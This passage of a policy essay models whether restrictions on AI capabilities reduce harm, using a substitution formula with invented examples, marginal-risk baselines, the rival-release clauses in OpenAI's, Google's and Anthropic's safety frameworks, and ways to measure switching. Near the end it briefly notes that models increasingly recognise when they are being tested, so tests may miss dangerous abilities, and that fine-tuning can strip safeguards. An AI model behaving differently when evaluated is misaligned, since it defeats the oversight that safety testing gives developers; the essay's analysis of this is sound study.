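Call the harm that people would do with the unrestricted model 1. After the restriction, residual use contributes *u*, and the use that moves to an alternative contributes *s* × *r*, the substitution share times the relative harm. Lost protection adds *p*, measured as a fraction of the original harm. Subtracting all of this from 1 gives the result:

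harm removed = 1 − *u* − *s* × *r* − *p*

In this formula, *s* is a fraction of all the original use, so *u* and *s* can't add up to more than 1. Many studies measure the substitution share only among people whom the restriction stopped, and that share must be multiplied by 1 − *u* to get *s*.

The numbers in these two examples are invented.

| | *u* | *s* | *r* | *p* | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
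| Restriction A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Restriction B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 1 − 0.1 − 0.91 − 0 = −0.01 |

Restriction A halves the harm, even though defenders lose some help. Restriction B leaves slightly more harm than before. A fifth of the affected users give up and nobody loses protection, but those who switch use an alternative that is 30 percent more harmful.

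A developer that doesn't know *r* can still calculate the threshold above which the restriction would backfire, which is (1 − *u* − *p*) / *s*. The threshold is 1.75 for A and about 1.29 for B. If *r* for the most likely alternative is clearly below the threshold, the developer doesn't need to know its exact value.

Developers can also use the formula to decide whether to close a loophole. Suppose the only effect of a stricter filter is to turn residual use into switching. Each attempt that moves then does *r* times as much harm as before, so the filter reduces total harm if *r* is below 1, even though nobody gives up, and increases it if *r* is above 1.

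Counts of deaths or losses, such as those from the Swiss army reform, measure *s* and *r* only in combination, which is enough to judge a past restriction. But a developer needs separate estimates of *s* and *r* to predict what will happen when the alternative improves.

### Impulsive attackers, determined attackers and defenders

An average over all users can be badly wrong, because the people who do most of the damage are often the most likely to switch to an alternative. In a hypothetical example, a developer restricts a model's hacking functions, which caused 100 units of harm before the restriction.

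| Group | Original harm | *u* | *s* | *r* | Harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive attackers | 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Determined attackers | 80 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Defenders | 0 | | | | 10, from lost protection |
| Total | 100 | | | | 54 |

The restriction removes 46 percent of the harm. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 attackers are impulsive. A survey that counted every attacker equally would find a substitution share of only 26 percent, and the formula would give a 67 percent reduction in harm. To get the right answer, the developer has to weight each group by the harm it does, which raises the substitution share to 68 percent.

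Vetted access for defenders changes two of the rows. If it halves the protection that defenders lose, the total falls by 5 units. But some determined attackers will gain access by lying. If their residual use rises from 0.1 to 0.15 and their switching falls by the same amount, they do 2 more units of harm, so vetting is still worthwhile. If their residual use rises to 0.3, they do 8 more units of harm, which exceeds the 5-unit reduction and makes vetting worse than admitting nobody.

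Developers could compare such estimates more easily if they defined their groups in the same way. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. The paper proposes describing attackers by six attributes before testing a model: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The time horizon matters especially when a restriction only delays people, because someone with a year to spare can wait for a better alternative.

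### What five months of lead time are worth

Relative harm rises as the alternatives improve, so a restriction that works in April may do nothing by September. In the next example, also invented, *u* stays at 0.1, *s* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.1. An alternative as harmful as the restricted model appears after five months, roughly the lead that Anthropic had with Claude Mythos Preview.

| Month | *r* | Harm removed that month |
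|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 32% |
| 6 and later | 1.0 | 0% |

Over the first five months, the restriction prevents as much harm as the unrestricted model would have caused in 2.4 months. From the sixth month on, the harm avoided because a few people give up only offsets the harm added by the lost protection, so the developer could lift the restriction without increasing harm. If the alternative were slightly more harmful than the restricted model, for example because nobody monitors it, keeping the restriction would increase harm. With *r* at 1.1, the increase would be 8 percent.

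The figure of 2.4 months overstates the benefit if attackers carry out the same attacks later. The restriction has then postponed the harm, and its lasting value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls such a period a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. If repairs made during the five months reduce harm by 10 percent over the following year, they prevent as much additional harm as would occur in 1.2 months without the restriction. If the reduction is only 2 percent, the equivalent is about a week. The calculation should exclude repairs that defenders would have made just as quickly without the delay.

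### The loss of ordinary benefits

Most people who use a restricted capability mean no harm, and the benefits they lose should be counted separately from lost protection. Lost protection is the kind of harm the restriction was meant to prevent, while a lost benefit might be an unwritten program or a student's wasted afternoon.

Suppose an unrestricted model would cause $10 million of harm a year, and a restriction would prevent $5 million of it. If the restriction costs 200,000 harmless users $15 each, the total loss is $3 million and the restriction is worthwhile. At $30 each, the loss is $6 million, which is more than the harm prevented. Each user loses only the difference in value between the restricted capability and the next best option. A good substitute therefore reduces the loss to ordinary users, but it also makes the restriction less effective against attackers.

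Keeping the entries separate also shows who gains and who loses. Converting them to money and adding them up cannot determine whether thousands of people should put up with an inconvenience so that a few avoid serious injury.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

People debating whether to release a model usually ask how much harm the release would add, which is the model's marginal risk. This equals the harm that withholding the model would remove, provided both calculations compare the same two situations. In example B, withholding the model slightly increases harm, so releasing it would slightly reduce harm.

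According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agreed by January 2025 that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk compared with existing alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had set out six steps for assessing that risk. The table applies them to a hypothetical open-weight model that writes fluent Icelandic.

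| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminals who know no Icelandic send pensioners emails that appear to come from their bank. |
| Assess the existing risk without open models | How much do these criminals already steal with translation software? |
| Assess the existing defences | How many emails do spam filters catch, and how many payments do banks stop? |
| Give evidence of the marginal risk | How many more people pay when the model has written the email? |
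| Assess how hard it is to defend against the added risk | Can banks stop the additional payments by checking large transfers? |
| State the uncertainty and assumptions | Do filters catch fluent emails as often as clumsy ones? |

The steps make it easier to see why experts disagree. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions, and that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. The steps don't specify how much added risk is too much. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework sets no exact criteria for the assessment.

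OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Zhang recounts that the company tested models on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and about as well as the open-weight DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and the company went ahead with it.

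How much risk the release added depends on the baseline. It seems to have added little beyond the risk from other open-weight models. Compared with OpenAI's closed model, it offered nearly the same ability without a provider who could monitor users, which may have increased risk considerably. The difference would be greatest for a novice who would otherwise have had only books and a search engine. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a brief by some of the researchers behind the six steps, which allows a comparison with either closed models or older technologies. A developer can therefore choose the baseline that makes the added risk look smaller without breaking any rule.

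Comparing a release with everything people can already get is the right way to predict its immediate effect, but the alternatives must be ones that the attacker in question could actually use for an attack. A closed model that refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests is a poor baseline for an open model that anyone can modify to answer all of them.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release isn't enough to predict how much harm will follow, because users can weaken a model's safeguards through further training, and stronger reasoning makes a poorly protected model more practical to misuse. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should prompt a new test.

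### How small additions become a large risk

Each release also changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose every developer may release a model that adds no more than 5 percent to the existing risk. Ten releases that each add the full 5 percent raise the risk by about 63 percent, since 1.05<sup>10</sup> is about 1.63, even though every developer has followed the rule. This is sometimes called a ratchet, after the device that moves in only one direction. The term fits open-weight models well because nobody can recall them, whereas a hosted model can drop out of the baseline if its provider withdraws it.

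Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week, and the expected harm is 20 units if neither releases its model and 100 if at least one does. Once company X has released its model, company Y can truthfully argue that its own release adds no harm. X could have argued the same if it expected Y to go ahead. Each release has a marginal risk of zero given the other, even though the two together add 80 units of expected harm.

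Measuring from a fixed date would stop the gradual increase. If a regulator allowed a total rise of 15 percent above the level of January 2026, two releases of 5 percent would fit within the limit, but a third would exceed it because the increases compound. The third developer might then have to withhold a useful model while people obtained nearly the same ability elsewhere. A regulator can deal with this by restricting all the developers at once, but a single developer has to choose between accepting a higher total and giving up the benefits of its own model for little reduction in harm.

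It would help if developers reported both the risk their model adds and the total risk from all models like it. The two are hard to compare in practice. Zhang, citing the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, writes that marginal-risk results can mislead because developers rarely share a common baseline.

### Policies that take rivals' models into account

The leading developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies, which are largely voluntary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The table compares how OpenAI's framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treat rival models.

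| Policy | What a rival's release can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. | OpenAI must confirm the release rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, Google considers the risk added by its own release to be probably low. | No separate conditions. This is one of several factors in deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. |
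| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by the risk that other companies' models already pose. | If the risk across the industry is high, Anthropic must compare itself with competitors and report the benefits and its efforts to get regulation. |

OpenAI's version may soon be out of date. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company planned to revise it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model as Critical for the first time and still linked to the 2025 framework.

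The OpenAI clause is stricter than Google's wording, but OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking it. When its internal safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. Only the clause requires a public announcement, so a rival's release could influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI declaring that it had lowered its standards.

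Anthropic's policy changed the most. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from models others have released.

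The defence of these provisions is that one company's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. Google makes the related point that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them. The formula supports this defence when an unguarded alternative is just as good, since *s* and *r* are then both high. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky adds in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't make similar ones.

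Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. One concern is that such clauses can lead one company after another to weaken its safeguards. Suppose that OpenAI and another careful company each stop 90 percent of dangerous requests, and a third company releases a comparable model that stops 30 percent. If both careful companies had OpenAI's clause, each could go down to just over 30 percent, provided it judged that this added little risk. The second to do so could treat the first one's weaker safeguards as part of the baseline. The requirement to stay above the rival keeps both companies from dropping their safeguards entirely, but it ties the minimum to the least careful developer.

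The developers also make most of these judgements themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, considers it an improvement overall but objects that Google still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework isn't much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards work. Safeguards can also be expensive, which gives a company a reason to conclude that it no longer needs them. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20 percent to computing costs.

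*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. That seems right, and it makes the conditions on the permission more important than the permission itself. Anthropic's approval rule at least makes it harder for executives to rely on the argument alone.

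Anthropic has also made two written commitments that could raise standards. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, meaning one that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards, and delay if necessary. Both commitments depend on Anthropic's assessment of its competitors, about whom it may know little.

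### Ways to measure switching

For most restrictions, the least certain number in the formula is *s*. A provider could measure part of it by introducing a restriction in stages, for example by applying a new filter to a random half of its business customers in March and to the rest in June. If 12 percent of the first half had stopped sending security requests by the end of May, compared with 5 percent of the others, the filter would probably account for the 7-point difference. The provider would then have to find out how many of those customers had gone elsewhere. No responsible company would leave a catastrophic use open to half its customers, so this method suits restrictions on less dangerous uses.

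Researchers could use outages as natural experiments. OpenRouter, the marketplace that Fradkin studied, publishes daily use and reliability figures for each model, so researchers could look for models that gain requests when a popular one fails. This would require the same two assumptions that Fradkin makes for new releases, that nothing else affects demand at the same time and that the event does not bring people to the marketplace or drive them away. An outage could easily violate the second assumption, because people who normally use a company's own website might come to OpenRouter while that website is down.

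OpenRouter also lets programmers choose a fallback model in advance, so some of the switching would be automatic. And because an outage soon ends, someone who would look for an alternative to a permanently restricted model may just wait and try again.

A sudden ban lasts longer, but it usually shuts out a whole population, as in Italy in 2023. Its effect on programmers is weak evidence of how it affects criminals, who have different reasons to persist.

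Surveys can reach people who leave no trace in a provider's records, if they answer honestly. Researchers can make honesty easier by having each person toss a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes, and the rest answer truthfully whether they have used an altered model after a refusal. A yes therefore doesn't reveal whether that person has used one. If 65 percent say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 15 from the half who answered the question, so about 30 percent of people have used an altered model after a refusal. The method needs a large sample, and it won't help with professional criminals who don't answer surveys.

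Providers could learn the most by comparing records. Suppose company X refuses requests from 1,000 people, and 120 of them send a similar request to company Y within a day. Among 1,000 people whose comparable requests X answered, 40 do the same. The refusals would then have sent about 80 people to Y, or 8 percent of those refused. An independent organisation could match coded account details so that neither company saw the other's customers. Matching the records would still seriously intrude on privacy, and might be justified only for the most dangerous kinds of request.

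None of these methods can track people who switch to a private copy of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues point out that the difficulty of tracking such models makes it harder to weigh their harms and benefits. Researchers can still set limits on *s*. If 10 percent of the use continues, 25 percent moves to other hosted models and the rest cannot be tracked, then *s* lies between 0.25 and 0.9. With a relative harm of 0.5 and no lost protection, the restriction removes between 45 and 78 percent of the harm, so it helps across the whole range.

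### What research on crime suggests

Until someone makes such measurements for AI, studies of crime prevention offer a rough starting point. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, such as better locks and street lighting. Critics had long argued that such measures would only move offenders elsewhere.

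The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had shifted, for example to another place or type of target. It had shifted in 26 percent of them. In 27 percent, crime had also fallen where nobody had taken any measures, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. For example, burglars who don't know which houses have new locks may avoid the whole street. For 13 of the evaluations, Guerette and Bowers could calculate the overall effect, including the surrounding areas. Where crime had moved, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction that the measure had achieved.

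The 26 percent measures how often any crime moved, not how much of it moved, so it is not a substitution share. Switching to another chatbot is also much easier than finding another neighbourhood to burgle, so risk probably shifts more often with AI. The review is better evidence against assuming that all the harm moves than for any particular value of *s*.

AI restrictions could also have benefits beyond the uses they block. A criminal who loses an account with one provider may assume that the others are watching too. When defenders use a head start to repair a widely used program, they also protect people whose attackers never wanted the restricted model. An evaluation that measures only risk shifting would leave out these benefits. Adding a term *d* for them gives 1 − *u* − *s* × *r* − *p* + *d*. If *d* were 0.05, restriction B would remove 4 percent of the harm instead of adding 1 percent.

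### Rare catastrophes

The formula is hardest to use for the events that developers fear most, such as an attack with an engineered virus. Scams and break-ins happen often enough to be counted. For a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody can measure how many people would attempt it or how many of them would switch to another model after a refusal. It is also impossible to measure how much more likely they would be to succeed with one model than with another, or how many attacks the restricted model would have helped to prevent.

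A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about how often catastrophes happen. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, four years without one are compatible with any average rate up to about 0.75 a year. If a restriction lowered the rate from one event in 100 years to one in 200, it would take centuries of observation to detect the change.

Tests can fill only part of the gap. They can give some idea of *u* by showing how often experts get past a model's safeguards, and a hint about *r* by showing whether an open-weight model answers technical questions as well as a restricted one. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6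 would help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

A developer can judge whether a restriction reduces harm overall without knowing the size of the original harm, which cancels out of the formula. Judging whether the restriction is worth its cost requires some idea of that harm, but it may be enough to know whether the harm exceeds a threshold. If a restriction costs ordinary users $3 million a year and removes half the risk, its benefit exceeds its cost when the expected harm without it is above $6 million a year. For a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, that means a probability above 6 in a million each year. Experts who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is higher than that. But the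 threshold assumes that the restriction removes half the risk. If an equally capable open-weight model is available and the few people who would try to cause such a catastrophe are all determined enough to use it, the restriction may remove almost none of the risk.
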